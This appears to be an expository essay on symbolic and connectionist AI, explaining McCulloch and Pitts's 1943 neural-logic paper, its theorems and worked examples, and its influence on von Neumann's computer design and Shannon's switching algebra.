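# Symbolic and connectionist AI, and the McCulloch-Pitts proposal that networks of neurons can carry out logic

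## Neurons, logic and two ways to build a thinking machine

Symbolic AI and connectionism are two schools of research into artificial intelligence. Symbolic AI builds intelligence from explicit symbols, which a program manipulates by rules. Connectionism builds it from networks of simple units whose connections change through learning. Both schools drew on a 1943 paper, *A Logical Calculus of the Ideas Immanent in Nervous Activity*, by Warren McCulloch, an American neurophysiologist and psychiatrist, and Walter Pitts, a logician of about twenty without a degree. The paper gave a method for wiring idealised nerve cells so that their firing matches statements of logic. The schools have long disagreed over whether a network can reason, and whether it must contain or use symbols to do so. Understanding the disagreement requires some physiology, some logic, and a rough idea of how present-day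 networks work.

### The nerve cell around 1940

A neuron, or nerve cell, has a body and a fibre called the axon, along which it sends brief electrical impulses. The axon ends very close to other neurons. The British physiologist Charles Sherrington named these junctions "synapses" in 1897, according to *The Hebb Synapse Before Hebb*, a history of early theories of memory. An impulse that reaches a synapse may help trigger an impulse in the next cell (excitation) or help prevent one (inhibition).

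By 1940 it was well established that nerve impulses come in only one size. Adrian's Nobel lecture, *The Activity of the Nerve Fibres* (1932), describes the recordings that showed this most directly. He and a colleague, Zotterman, cut down a small frog muscle until it held a single sense organ, stretched the muscle, and amplified the electrical changes in the organ's single nerve fibre. Stretching the muscle further did not change the size or duration of the impulses, but it raised their rate from about 10 a second to 50 or more. Physiologists call this behaviour all-or-none because the fibre either fires completely or does not fire. After each impulse, the fibre cannot fire again for a short time, called the refractory period.

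A neuron fires only if it receives enough excitation to reach its threshold at that moment. Summing up the physiology of their day, McCulloch and Pitts wrote that there was no known case of a neuron firing from excitation through a single synapse. Impulses had to arrive at several neighbouring synapses within roughly a quarter of a millisecond, and the neuron's own impulse followed after a synaptic delay of more than half a millisecond. Travel time along the axon mattered much less, because long axons are usually thick and thick axons conduct fast.

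The evidence for inhibition was weaker, so any theory built on it in 1943 was partly speculative. Sherrington (1932), in *Inhibition as a Coordinative Factor*, had to measure inhibition indirectly, by how far it reduced a standard reflex twitch in a muscle. Two bursts of inhibitory impulses reduced the twitch more than one did, and an extra burst of excitation cancelled part of the inhibition. He concluded that excitation and inhibition add up at the individual neuron, with opposite signs. How this happened physically remained unclear. Physiologists were still arguing over whether signals cross the synapse electrically or chemically, a dispute that *Minding the gap*, a history of the research, follows in detail. The psychologist Donald Hebb recalled that even in 1949, when his theory of learning appeared, "the existence of a neural inhibition was not definitely known" (reprinted in *Donald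 O. Hebb and the Organization of Behavior*).

Adrian's results were also a slightly awkward fit for the use McCulloch and Pitts made of them. If the strength of a stimulus shows in the rate of firing, the rate, which varies smoothly, is the obvious thing to study. Mainstream physiologists studied it, according to the philosopher Piccinini (2004) in *The First Computational Theory of Mind and Brain*. McCulloch and Pitts looked at the single impulse instead. At a given moment a neuron either fires or does not, so it corresponds naturally to a statement that is either true or false.

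### Propositions, connectives and inference

A proposition is a statement that is true or false, such as "The fuse has blown" or "The lamp is dark". Logicians abbreviate propositions with letters and build longer ones from them with connectives: not, and, or, if-then. A truth table shows whether the longer proposition is true or false for every combination of true and false among its parts.

| A | B | not A | A and B | A or B | if A then B |
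|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| true | true | false | true | true | true |
| true | false | false | false | true | false |
| false | true | true | false | true | true |
| false | false | true | false | false | true |

Two of these columns differ from everyday usage. "A or B" is true even when both A and B are true. "If A then B" does not mean that A causes B. It is false only when A is true and B is false, so it is true whenever A is false.

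An inference from premises to a conclusion is valid when no possible case makes all the premises true and the conclusion false. For example, the premises "If the fuse has blown, the lamp is dark" and "The fuse has blown" lead to the conclusion "The lamp is dark". If A stands for "The fuse has blown" and B for "The lamp is dark", both premises are true only in the first row of the table, where B is also true, so the inference is valid. The reverse inference, from "If A then B" and "B" to "A", is invalid because the third row makes both premises true and the conclusion false, as when the fuse is intact but somebody has switched the lamp off. Neither result depends on A and B being about fuses and lamps, because validity depends only on the form of the inference.

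### Realising an inference and deriving a conclusion

A machine can have to do with logic in two quite different ways, and much of the later argument turns on keeping them apart.

A burglar alarm might contain one artificial neuron with two input lines, one from a door sensor and one from a clock that sends impulses at night. The neuron fires when both lines are active and at no other time, so it fires exactly when the proposition "The door is open and it is night" is true. Wiring of this kind *realises an inference*, meaning that an output fires exactly when a given logical formula about the inputs is true. The alarm contains no sentences, though an onlooker may describe it as having concluded something from two premises. Giving it a further premise, such as "The owner is coming home late", would require adding a wire.

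*Deriving a conclusion* means producing new statements from given ones, step by step, by rules that apply to their form. Suppose a clerk has a notepad and one instruction: if the pad has a line of the form "If P, then Q" and another line that reads P, write Q on a new line. The pad starts with "If the fuse has blown, then the lamp is dark", "If the lamp is dark, then the stairs are unsafe" and "The fuse has blown". The clerk writes "The lamp is dark" and then uses that line to write "The stairs are unsafe". Each new statement can serve as a premise for the next step, and the same instruction works for subjects that its author never thought of.

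Despite its title, the 1943 paper is about realising logic in networks of neurons. Piccinini explains that a calculus, strictly speaking, has both a grammar, which determines which strings of symbols are well formed, and a deductive system, which sets the axioms, or starting points, and determines which statements follow from which. The logician Frederic Fitch observed in a review that McCulloch and Pitts had not quite produced a logical calculus. According to Piccinini, this is because they defined a grammar for describing what neurons do, but no deductive system. McCulloch was less careful about this distinction when he described his nets in a later letter as "pulling consequences out of premises".

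A network could still derive conclusions. The chips in a digital computer consist of small circuits that each implement a simple formula, and engineers arrange enormous numbers of them into a machine that can do the clerk's job. Researchers disagree about whether a network needs such an arrangement to reason, and whether it can acquire one without an engineer.

### Symbols and Turing machines

The clerk works on symbols. In a computer program, a symbol is a mark that stands for something and that the program can store, copy and compare with other marks. Given the entries "parent(Ann, Bill)" and "parent(Bill, Carol)" and a rule that the parent of a parent is a grandparent, a program can add the entry "grandparent(Ann, Carol)". It matches the marks by their shape and position, so it would go through the same steps if someone replaced the three names throughout with three others.

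In 1936 the British mathematician Alan Turing reduced this sort of work to a few simple operations. The Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Turing machines* (1998) defines a Turing machine as having a tape of unlimited length, divided into squares, and a finite number of internal configurations. Each square is blank or holds one symbol from a finite alphabet. The machine scans one square at a time. Depending on what is in the square and on its own configuration, it prints or erases a symbol there or moves to a neighbouring square. Two rules are enough to add one to a number written on the tape as a row of strokes, so that three strokes become four. The machine moves right whenever it scans a stroke, and when it reaches a blank square it prints a stroke and stops.

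According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Turing Machines*, Turing devised these imaginary machines to find the limits of what anyone can compute. He argued that some Turing machine can calculate anything a person can calculate by following a fixed method, a claim now known as the Church–Turing thesis. He also proved that a single "universal" machine can compute whatever any Turing machine can. The machines need their tape because it gives them unlimited room for intermediate results. A fixed collection of neurons lacks this unlimited storage, and McCulloch and Pitts acknowledged that their nets would need a tape to match Turing's machines.

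### Networks that learn

McCulloch and Pitts worked with nets whose structure was fixed. A modern artificial network also consists of simple units, but each connection between them has an adjustable number called its weight. Each unit multiplies every incoming signal by its connection's weight, adds up the results, and applies a simple function to the sum to determine its activity. Signals with negative weights inhibit the unit. Changing the weights can change which logical function a unit computes. Suppose a unit becomes active when its sum reaches 0.8, and it has two inputs, each either 0 or 1. If both weights are 0.5, the unit needs both inputs to become active, so it computes "A and B". If both weights are 0.9, one input is enough, so it computes "A or B".

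Training is the search for good weights. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Connectionism* illustrates the most widely used method, backpropagation, with a network that sorts photographs of faces into male and female. The weights start at random values. The network receives a photograph as a pattern of brightness values, and the training procedure compares its output with the correct answer. The procedure then adjusts every weight slightly to bring the output closer to that answer, and moves on to the next photograph. After many rounds, the network may also classify faces that were not among its examples. Whatever it has learned is stored in the weights, without anyone having written a rule for telling the faces apart.

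A large language model is a network of this kind that has learned to predict text. In *Whither symbols in the era of advanced neural networks?*, Griffiths, Lake and colleagues (2025) describe how developers usually train a network of up to trillions of weights on trillions of tokens (words or pieces of words) to predict the next token from the ones before it. Nearly all current language models use a design called the transformer, in which each position in a text can draw on earlier ones, such as when a "she" late in a paragraph refers to a name at its start. To write, the model produces one token, adds it to the text, and predicts again.

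Developers also train these models to write intermediate text, called a chain of thought, before they answer. The model can draw on what it has already written, so a partial result in the third line is still available in the tenth. This text looks much like the clerk's notepad, but it is harder to establish whether it serves the same function.

### The two schools and the question between them

In symbolic AI, thinking is the clerk's work on a larger scale. Knowledge is written as strings of symbols, and a program follows instructions to produce new strings from them, one after another. Philosophers call the view that the human mind works this way "classical". Its supporters usually point to language and logic, where a few rules seem to cover endless new cases.

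Connectionists hold that knowledge lies in a network's weights and that thinking is the spread of graded activity through the network. Programmers choose the network's design and the training examples, and training sets the weights. To support this approach, connectionists usually cite the resemblance between such networks and the brain, and abilities that people have never managed to reduce to exact rules, such as recognising a face in bad light.

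Each school makes a claim about machines and a claim about minds, and a person can accept one without the other. An engineer may prefer networks because they work and have no opinion on how people think. The question of whether a network can reason, and whether it needs symbols to do so, also has more than two possible answers. A network might reason without anything inside it that could properly be called a symbol. It might develop symbols in its patterns of activity during training. Or it might depend on symbols outside itself, such as the text it writes or a separate program that checks its proofs. Even a network without symbols of its own may depend heavily on symbols that people created. Griffiths and colleagues note that today's capable networks have typically learned from data generated by symbolic systems, including human language and computer code.

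Symbolic and connectionist AI have been less separate than their names suggest. McCulloch and Pitts described neurons in the notation of logic before either school existed. Their friend Lettvin recalled in *Warren and Walter* that the paper made its strongest impression on the people who later began artificial intelligence. Seymour Papert wrote the introduction to the volume of McCulloch's essays that reprints the paper, and soon afterwards co-wrote the best-known critique of simple learning networks. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, many connectionists do not regard their work as a challenge to the classical, symbolic view. Some hold that the brain is a network that implements a symbolic processor. Others have combined the two approaches, including Paul Smolensky, who worked out a way to store symbolic structures in a network's activity and retrieve them.

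## How McCulloch and Pitts turned neurons into logic

McCulloch had the central idea long before he had the mathematics for it. In the mid-1920s he tried to define the smallest possible mental event, which he named the "psychon" and compared to the chemist's atom. In a later description, quoted by Abraham (2002) in *(Physio)logical Circuits*, he said that a psychon either happened or did not, and happened only if its cause had happened. Its occurrence therefore implied something about the moment before, and several psychons could combine into the equivalent of a longer proposition. Around 1929 McCulloch realised that the all-or-none impulses of neurons fitted this description. He began to describe neurons' activity in propositional logic, with a time attached to each proposition, but he could not make sense of closed loops of neurons, where, as Piccinini explains, a nervous event seemed to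 be its own ancestor.

Pitts supplied the missing mathematics. He had run away from home at fifteen and attended classes at the University of Chicago without enrolling, including those of the logician Rudolf Carnap. In *Notes on McCulloch-Pitts A Logical Calculus of the Ideas Immanent*, Blum retells a story McCulloch liked, in which Pitts walked into Carnap's office and told him that a paragraph in his book was unclear, and Carnap reread it and agreed.

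Pitts also belonged to a Chicago group that already studied neural networks mathematically. Its leader, the physicist Nicolas Rashevsky, wanted a theoretical biology modelled on theoretical physics. He defended highly simplified models by arguing that physicists also start with things that do not exist, such as ideal fluids. He used continuous mathematics, with differential equations describing how excitation and inhibition build up and how fast neurons fire as a result. A colleague, Alston Householder, worked out the steady activity that networks with loops reach under constant stimulation. Pitts extended this to networks whose activity had not yet settled, and two of his ideas reappear in the 1943 paper. He measured time in equal steps, each long enough for an impulse to travel down one fibre and cross one synapse. He also posed the "inverse network problem" of constructing a network that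 produces a given pattern of activity. None of this work used logic, and Piccinini thinks McCulloch brought logic to the partnership.

McCulloch and Pitts met in 1941 or early 1942. McCulloch remembered first seeing Pitts at Rashevsky's seminar, but Abraham says their friend Lettvin introduced them. Pitts moved in with McCulloch's family, and according to Kay's *From Logical Neurons to Poetic Embodiments of Mind* (2001), the two often worked late into the night for two years. McCulloch said Pitts did the difficult technical work. They wrote the paper in Carnap's symbolism, which McCulloch later regretted. In a conversation that Arbib reprints in *Comments on A Logical Calculus of the Ideas Immanent in Nervous Activity*, he compared it to doing "long division with Roman numerals". Most of the argument is short in modern notation.

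### Five assumptions

McCulloch and Pitts assumed the following about neurons:

1. A neuron's activity is all-or-none.
2. A neuron fires only when a fixed number of its synapses are active at nearly the same moment. This number does not depend on what the neuron did before or on where the synapses lie.
3. The only delay that matters is the delay at the synapse.
4. A single active inhibitory synapse absolutely prevents the neuron from firing at that moment.
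5. The structure of the net does not change with time.

McCulloch and Pitts knew that learning permanently changes real nets and that the number of synapses needed to excite a neuron is not really fixed. In their summary of the physiology, they described how a neuron, after its refractory period, sometimes becomes more excitable than normal and then less so before it settles. Piccinini lists absolute inhibition as another assumption they admitted was false, but they wrote more cautiously that experiments had not yet shown whether inhibition blocks a neuron outright or only makes it harder to excite.

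The assumption about delay matters most because it puts every neuron in the net on one clock, so that what happens in one step depends only on the step before. Piccinini points out that this allowed McCulloch and Pitts to drop differential equations. If time comes in steps and a neuron has only two states, a list of true and false statements describes the net completely.

McCulloch and Pitts argued that the false assumptions were harmless. They claimed that for any net that breaks these assumptions, one can construct another that obeys them and gives the same results, though perhaps a few steps later.

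### What one cell can do

A McCulloch-Pitts neuron, or cell for short, fires if the number of its excitatory synapses that were active one step ago reaches its threshold and none of its inhibitory synapses were active then. Otherwise it stays silent.

In modern notation, N(t) is 1 if the cell fires at step t and 0 if it does not. Suppose the cell has threshold θ and receives n1 excitatory synapses from cell 1, n2 from cell 2, and so on. Then:

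N(t) = 1 if and only if n1·N1(t-1) + n2·N2(t-1) + … ≥ θ, and no inhibitory input fired at t-1.

In the 1943 paper, excitation must exceed the threshold for a neuron to fire, whereas under the usual modern convention it only has to reach the threshold. A neuron that needs two active synapses to fire therefore has a threshold of 1 in the paper and 2 in modern notation.

Abraham explains that every cell in the paper's diagrams needs two active synapses to fire, which is consistent with McCulloch and Pitts's remark that no single synapse was known to fire a neuron. With the threshold at 2, the connective a cell computes depends on the choice of synapses. The table gives the number of active excitatory synapses and the result one step later.

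| Cell 1 | Cell 2 | "1 or 2" (two synapses from each) | "1 and 2" (one synapse from each) | "1 and not 2" (two synapses from cell 1, an inhibitory one from cell 2) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| fires | fires | 4: fires | 2: fires | 2, but blocked: silent |
| fires | silent | 2: fires | 1: silent | 2: fires |
| silent | fires | 2: fires | 1: silent | 0, and blocked: silent |
| silent | silent | 0: silent | 0: silent | 0: silent |

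McCulloch and Pitts used one more basic element, a cell with two synapses from a single input and no others. It repeats its input one step later and so serves as a delay.

The networks need inhibition to carry out logic. If neurons could only excite one another, extra input could never silence a neuron, and no network could compute "1 and not 2". Blum recalls that neurophysiologists objected at the time that nobody had found inhibition in the cortex. McCulloch and Pitts included it because the mathematics required it, and experimenters found it later. But they also had some experimental evidence. Their paper cites recent findings of inhibition that took less than a millisecond, too fast for a chain of intermediate neurons, and they concluded that some synapses must inhibit a neuron directly.

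### From nets to formulas and back

To describe whole nets, McCulloch and Pitts wrote N3(t) for "cell 3 fires at step t". They built longer formulas with four operations: "or", "and", "and not", and a shift of one step back in time. "Not" could not be used on its own. They called these formulas temporal propositional expressions, and set out to calculate the behaviour of any given net and to find a net for any given behaviour. The second task was Pitts's earlier inverse network problem, with logical formulas in place of firing rates.

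By Theorem I, every net without loops has a formula of this kind for each of its cells. The proof is a procedure. Suppose cell X has a threshold of 2, one excitatory synapse from each of A, B and C, and an inhibitory synapse from D. X fires at step t exactly when, at t-1, at least two of A, B and C fired and D did not:

X(t) if and only if [(A and B) or (A and C) or (B and C)] and not D, all at t-1.

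If D is itself an "or" cell with inputs E and F, then "E or F, at t-2" can replace "D, at t-1". These substitutions continue until the formula contains only the cells at the edge of the net, which receive nothing from other cells. The process must end because the net has no loops.

By Theorem II, every formula of this kind has a loop-free net that realises it. The method is to start with the innermost brackets and work outwards, adding one of the four basic elements for each operation. The only complication is timing. In "p and (q or r)", the "or" takes a step, so p has to pass through a delay cell to reach the "and" cell at the same moment as the result of the "or". The output then depends on the inputs from two steps earlier. McCulloch and Pitts accepted any fixed delay of this sort. Piccinini notes a gap in their written proof, which does not show how to combine nets of arbitrary size,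 but he considers it unimportant. The method lasted longer than the theory of the brain it came from, because the mathematician John von Neumann soon adapted it to computer design.

The wiring of a loop-free net determines what each of its cells will do. But indefinitely many nets can realise any given formula, so nobody can work out how a net is wired from what it does.

Under Theorem III, a loop-free net can realise a sentence built from simple ones with the usual logical connectives only if that sentence is false when all its simple parts are false. This is because every cell has a threshold above zero, so a net that receives no input produces no output. The condition excludes "not p", which is true when p is false, and "if p then q", which is true when both p and q are false.

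The remedy is an extra cell that fires at every step. This constant cell has two excitatory synapses on an output cell, which are enough to keep the output firing. A second cell computes "p and not q" and inhibits the output. The output then fails to fire only when p was true and q false two steps earlier, so it fires exactly when "if p then q" is true. If p is "The fuse has blown" and q is "The lamp is dark", the output fires unless the fuse had blown and the lamp was still lit two steps earlier. The constant cell can be an ordinary neuron with two synapses on itself, which keeps firing once something has started it.

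"Exactly one of p and q" is false when both parts are false, so it passes the test of Theorem III, but a single cell cannot compute it. For p alone to fire the cell, it needs enough excitatory synapses to reach the threshold and must not inhibit the cell. The same holds for q. But then p and q together also reach the threshold, and since neither inhibits the cell, it fires when it should not.

Two layers of cells solve the problem. Cell A receives two excitatory synapses from p and an inhibitory one from q. Cell B receives two excitatory synapses from q and an inhibitory one from p. An "or" cell with two synapses from each of A and B gives the output.

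| p | q | A: p and not q | B: q and not p | Output, two steps after p and q |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| fires | fires | silent | silent | silent |
| fires | silent | fires | silent | fires |
| silent | fires | silent | fires | fires |
| silent | silent | silent | silent | silent |

### An illusion of heat

The paper contains one worked example from psychology. If a cold object touches the skin for a moment, a person feels heat. If the object stays longer, the person feels only cold. McCulloch and Pitts assumed a heat receptor (cell 1), a cold receptor (cell 2), and two further cells whose firing goes with a sensation of heat (cell 3) and of cold (cell 4). They then wrote down the behaviour they wanted:

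N3(t) if and only if N1(t-1), or [N2(t-3) and not N2(t-2)].

N4(t) if and only if N2(t-2) and N2(t-1).

The heat cell fires one step after the heat receptor does. It also fires if the cold receptor was active three steps earlier but inactive two steps earlier. The cold cell fires only after the cold receptor has been active for two successive steps.

Two extra cells complete the net. One is a delay cell, which repeats the cold receptor's activity one step later. An "and" cell produces the sensation of cold when the delay cell and the cold receptor fire together, which means cooling has lasted two steps. The other extra cell is an "and not" cell, which fires when the delay cell fires without the cold receptor, meaning cooling has just stopped. It signals the heat cell, an "or" cell whose other input is the heat receptor.

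The table follows a cooling that lasts one step and another that lasts two. The heat receptor is silent throughout.

| Step | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **One-step cooling:** cold receptor | fires | – | – | – | – | – |
| cold cell | – | – | – | – | – | – |
| heat cell | – | – | – | fires | – | – |
| **Two-step cooling:** cold receptor | fires | fires | – | – | – | – |
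| cold cell | – | – | fires | – | – | – |
| heat cell | – | – | – | – | fires | – |

For the one-step cooling, the formula correctly produces heat and no cold. For the two-step cooling, it correctly produces cold at step 3 with no heat before it, but the heat cell then fires at step 5. The formula always adds a flash of heat at the end of a cooling, however long, because the last moment meets the same condition as a brief touch. This contradicts McCulloch and Pitts's description of the longer cooling, in which the person feels only cold. A simple fix is to require also that the cold receptor was inactive four steps before the heat cell fires. A brief touch then still fires the heat cell, but the end of a longer cooling does not.

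The slip does not affect the theorems, and it came to light only because the hypothesis was exact enough to work through by hand. The example is weak evidence about how the skin or the brain works. McCulloch and Pitts acknowledged that other assumptions about the receptors would give different nets with the same illusion, and Piccinini accordingly treats the net as a possible mechanism, not a proposal about the actual one. McCulloch and Pitts instead drew a philosophical lesson from the example, that how well perception corresponds to the outside world depends on the wiring between them.

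### How the paper set learning aside

McCulloch and Pitts used Theorems IV to VII to prove their claim that the false assumptions were harmless. One assumption was absolute inhibition, in which a single active inhibitory synapse blocks a cell from firing. If the synapse instead raises the cell's threshold by one, the condition for firing is still a combination of "and", "or" and "and not", so by Theorem II a net with absolute inhibition can reproduce it. Conversely, a net with threshold-raising synapses can reproduce absolute inhibition if each inhibitory fibre has so many synapses that no amount of excitation can overcome them.

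McCulloch and Pitts treated changes in excitability the same way. If a neuron becomes harder to excite after firing, chains of cells leading from the neuron back to itself can deliver the right amount of inhibition at each later step. If impulses that arrive at different times add up, chains of cells can delay the early ones until the late ones arrive.

Learning was the hard case because it appears to change the net itself. McCulloch and Pitts described the simplest form it might take, in which some nerve endings cannot at first excite a neuron. If these endings are ever active when the neuron fires, they become ordinary synapses and can excite it from then on. By Theorem VII, a loop in a net of fixed structure can replace any such alterable synapse.

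Suppose cell 1 responds to a bell, cell 2 responds to food, and cell 3 makes a dog salivate. Food should always fire cell 3, but the bell should fire it only if bell and food have occurred together before. A network can do this with a memory cell that has a threshold of 2 and receives one synapse from the bell cell, one from the food cell and two from itself. The bell alone gives the memory cell a count of 1, so it doesn't fire. Bell and food together give it 2, so it fires, and its own two synapses then keep it firing. Cell 3 also has a threshold of 2, and it receives two synapses from the food cell, one from the bell cell and one from the memory cell. Before the pairing, the bell alone gives cell 3 a count of 1, so the dog doesn't salivate. Afterward, the bell and memory cells together give it 2, so the dog salivates at the sound even though no synapse has changed.

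The equivalence is correct, but McCulloch and Pitts wrote that "neither of us conceives the formal equivalence to be a factual explanation." They believed that real learning is a lasting change in the nervous system, since it survives sleep, anaesthesia, convulsions and coma. An impulse circulating in a loop would presumably not survive all of these. They claimed only that learning, however it works, gives no reason to think that the logical description of a net fails.

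To replace a net that learns with a fixed one, somebody has to install the memory cell between bell and food before the dog hears its first bell. If the dog might learn to connect food with any of a thousand sounds, the net needs a thousand such cells, because everything the dog could ever learn must already be in the wiring. McCulloch and Pitts had shown how to represent the outcome of learning in a fixed net. How a net might arrive at useful connections that no designer foresaw was a different problem, and it became the central one for connectionism.

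The loops in Theorem VII are simple cases of what the paper calls nets with circles. In the paper's third part, McCulloch and Pitts attempt a general theory of these nets. Arbib judges that theory incomplete and full of errors, though he thinks their theory of loop-free nets is excellent.

### What the authors claimed about the mind

In the blog post *Did McCulloch and Pitts 1943 Offer a Theory of Cognition*, Piccinini rejects some readers' view that the 1943 paper is only a theory of nerve activity. The paper's closing section supports him, since it moves from circuits to knowledge, psychology and mental illness within two pages.

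Anyone who knows a net's wiring and the present state of every cell can calculate the next state, but in general cannot calculate the previous one. When an "or" cell fires, we cannot tell which input caused it, and when a loop is active, we cannot tell how long ago it started. McCulloch and Pitts concluded from this that our knowledge of the world is "incomplete as to space and indefinite as to time". They did not see this only as a defect, since leaving out detail also makes knowledge general enough to be useful.

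If the brain is such a net, a change in its wiring also changes what its activity can reveal about the world. McCulloch and Pitts connected this with hallucinations, delusions and confusion. Their view contrasts with later work on networks, in which a network learns by changing its connections.

Immanuel Kant held that we can know only how things appear to us, never the "thing in itself". McCulloch and Pitts went on to claim that once the net is specified, the thing in itself "ceases to be unknowable". Piccinini finds this unclear and suggests that they had in mind a person who knows the structure and past activity of her own net and can therefore work out what stimulated it. Yet McCulloch and Pitts had just argued that activity in the net never fully determines what stimulated it.

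McCulloch and Pitts made even larger claims about psychology. They identified McCulloch's psychon with the activity of a single neuron. That activity, they wrote, is "inherently propositional", so every mental event is about something, and the basic relations among mental events are those of two-valued logic. A full description of the net would therefore give psychology everything it could achieve. They also held that a system behaves purposefully if it compares its input with some activity inside it and acts to reduce the difference, and that organisms contain many such systems.

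Finally, McCulloch and Pitts told psychiatrists that "for prognosis, history is never necessary". This follows from their model, because the present state and the wiring determine the future. But it is of no use in a clinic, where nobody knows the state of every neuron and the patient's history may be the best evidence available. McCulloch and Pitts conceded most of this when they added that behaviour never reveals which net produced it. They also wrote that science could now understand diseased minds in terms of neurophysiology. But in a letter from early 1943, which Piccinini quotes, McCulloch explained that they had deliberately left malfunctions out of the theory, because these belonged to "a theory of error" and not to a theory of knowledge.

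Kay reasonably calls the premises grossly oversimplified and the goals unrealistic. The main problem, though, is that the argument would still be missing two steps even if real neurons behaved exactly like the cells in the paper.

### Derivation and content

Fitch complained that the paper, despite its title, contains no proper logical calculus. He was well placed to judge, since McCulloch had attended his lectures at Yale and had urged him to work on the logic of neural nets. The net for "if p then q" illustrates his point. It computes whether the conditional is true, but it cannot use the conditional as a premise. Someone who accepts the conditional and learns that p is true will conclude q. When p fires in the net, whether q fires still depends on q's own inputs, and if q does not fire, the output does not fire either, because the conditional is then false.

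A fibre could instead run from p to q, so that q fires whenever p has fired. The network then carries out the step from p to q, but, as with the burglar alarm, each additional premise requires more wiring.

McCulloch had a partial answer. In a 1942 letter that Piccinini quotes, he wrote that outgoing impulses are related to incoming ones as logical consequences are to their antecedents. This is partly right. When cell 1 fires an "or" cell, "1 or 2" does follow from "1", and something similar holds for every cell that fires. But many other statements also follow from "1", and only the wiring determines which of them the net produces. The only real derivation in the paper is the substitution of formulas in the proof of Theorem I, which the logician carries out, not the net. A larger net could carry out such substitutions itself, as a computer's circuits do, but McCulloch and Pitts had not described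 one.

The other missing step, and Piccinini's main criticism, concerns meaning. A proposition such as "Cell 4 fires at step 3" can describe an impulse without the impulse itself meaning anything, such as that the skin is cold. Everything McCulloch and Pitts proved concerns propositions that describe impulses. The all-or-none law makes such descriptions possible, but they are equally possible for light switches, mousetraps or rows of dominoes, which nobody believes have thoughts. In the heat example, McCulloch and Pitts stipulate the meaning by assuming neurons "whose activity implies a sensation". Piccinini concludes that they treated the mapping from impulses to propositions as if it gave the impulses propositional content, an inference he calls "dubious at best".

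McCulloch did have a view of where the content comes from. He held that nervous activity is related to the outside world as a proposition is to what it proposes, and that an impulse in some sense asserts its own cause. This is plausible for a receptor in the skin, but harder to apply to cells further in, such as the heat cell in the paper's own example. That cell fires in response to either warmth or the end of a cooling. If an impulse means whatever causes it, then the heat cell's impulse means "warmth, or the end of a cooling". That is true after a brief touch with a cold object, so there is no illusion to explain. To count as an illusion, the impulse has to mean warmth even when cold produced it, and nothing in the wiring or the formula explains why it should. According to Piccinini, McCulloch never stated the problem of how mental states come to have content, and writers on computational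 theories of mind took it up explicitly only in the late 1960s.

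## How one paper fed two schools, 1943 to 1958

McCulloch and Pitts wanted to explain the mind, but the first people to make practical use of their nets were computer designers. According to Kay, the mathematician Norbert Wiener quickly saw what the 1943 paper meant for computing machines and told his friend John von Neumann about it.

### Von Neumann's circuits and Shannon's relays

In early 1945 von Neumann wrote *First Draft of a Report on the EDVAC*, about an electronic computer that engineers at the University of Pennsylvania were planning. Its only citation is to McCulloch and Pitts's 1943 paper, according to a column in Communications of the ACM. Von Neumann called the machine's basic switching elements "neurons", its larger parts "organs" and its storage unit "memory". *Conjoined Twins*, a history of early AI and computer science in Communications of the ACM, points out that "memory"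 sounded as strange then as the other terms do now.

Adding two binary digits shows how such nets do arithmetic. In binary, 1 plus 1 makes 10, so an adder needs two outputs. The two-layer net for "exactly one of p and q" computes the right-hand digit, which is 1 when exactly one input is 1. An "and" cell computes the carried digit, which is 1 when both inputs are 1, and a delay cell after it makes the two digits arrive together. Kay writes that von Neumann modeled the EDVAC's memory on the closed loops in McCulloch and Pitts's nets, since a pulse that keeps circulating can store a digit.

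Von Neumann kept the all-or-none cell, the threshold and the division of time into steps. He compared the machine's input and output to sensory and motor neurons, but the design did not depend on the comparison. He also avoided calling computers brains. In his last, unfinished lectures, he argued that real neurons mix digital and analog operation, so they are not equivalent to switches.

Symbolic AI needed stored programs as well as good circuits. The EDVAC was designed to store its instructions in memory as coded numbers, so the same circuits could do any job for which somebody had written instructions. A McCulloch-Pitts net needed more wiring for each new premise, but a stored-program computer could hold the premise as another entry in memory. The logician Martin Davis credited the stored program to Turing's 1936 paper, but according to the Communications of the ACM column, whether that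 is plausible depends on what kind of innovation one takes the computer to be.

Logic circuits did not need neurons either. Shannon (1938), in *A Symbolic Analysis of Relay and Switching Circuits*, a paper drawn from his master's thesis at MIT, wanted to build telephone exchanges and motor controls from as few parts as possible. These contained relays, which are switches that an electric current operates. Shannon gave a circuit the value 1 if it was open, so that no current could pass, and 0 if it was closed. Two switches in series block the current if either is open, which corresponds to "or". Two switches in parallel block it only if both are open, which corresponds to "and". For "not", he used a contact that opens when the relay's other contacts close. Every theorem of propositional logic was therefore also a theorem about relay circuits, and could be used to simplify them. One of his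 examples has thirteen contacts:

W + W′(X + Y) + (X + Z)(S + W′ + Z)(Z′ + Y + S′V)

Shannon's algebra reduces the circuit to W + X + Y + ZS′V, which needs only six contacts. Here + means "or", letters written side by side mean "and", and a prime means "not".

Shannon needed almost nothing extra to produce "not" because a relay circuit has a power supply that is always on, whereas McCulloch and Pitts had to add a constantly firing cell for the same purpose. Shannon's basic algebra treats relays as switching instantly, while every operation in the 1943 nets takes one step. That may have made the nets more convenient for von Neumann, who had to follow pulses through a machine. Von Neumann's notation also reached Turing, who was using it by 1946, according to Piccinini.

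### Recognising a chord in any key

While von Neumann was turning their nets into computer parts, McCulloch and Pitts were moving away from exact wiring. Pitts and McCulloch (1947), in *How We Know Universals*, asked how a brain can recognise a square at any size or a chord at any pitch. Their answer was to average over all the versions of a pattern that ought to count as the same:

a = (1/N) · Σ f(Tφ)

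The pattern φ records which neurons are active. T stands for one of N permitted changes, such as a shift in pitch, and f is any measurement of the resulting pattern. The sum adds the measurements for all N changes. Shifting the original pattern only reorders the terms of the sum, so the average stays the same.

Suppose twelve notes are arranged in a ring and f is 1 when notes 1, 5 and 8 are all active, as in a C major chord. For any major chord, exactly one of the twelve possible shifts moves it onto those three notes, so the average of f over the shifts is 1/12 in every key. No shift moves a minor chord onto them, so its average is 0.

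A separate detector for every shift would take too many neurons, so Pitts and McCulloch suggested that the brain does the comparisons one after another. Fibres enter the hearing area of the cortex at a slant, so each layer could receive a copy of the sound pattern slightly shifted in pitch. A wave of background excitation would activate the layers in turn, and cells below would add up the results over a full sweep. They identified this wave with the alpha rhythm, a known electrical rhythm of the cortex. They also described a second mechanism, which brings a pattern to a standard form before the brain examines it. Their example was the reflex that turns the eyes until an object's image falls on the centre of the retina.

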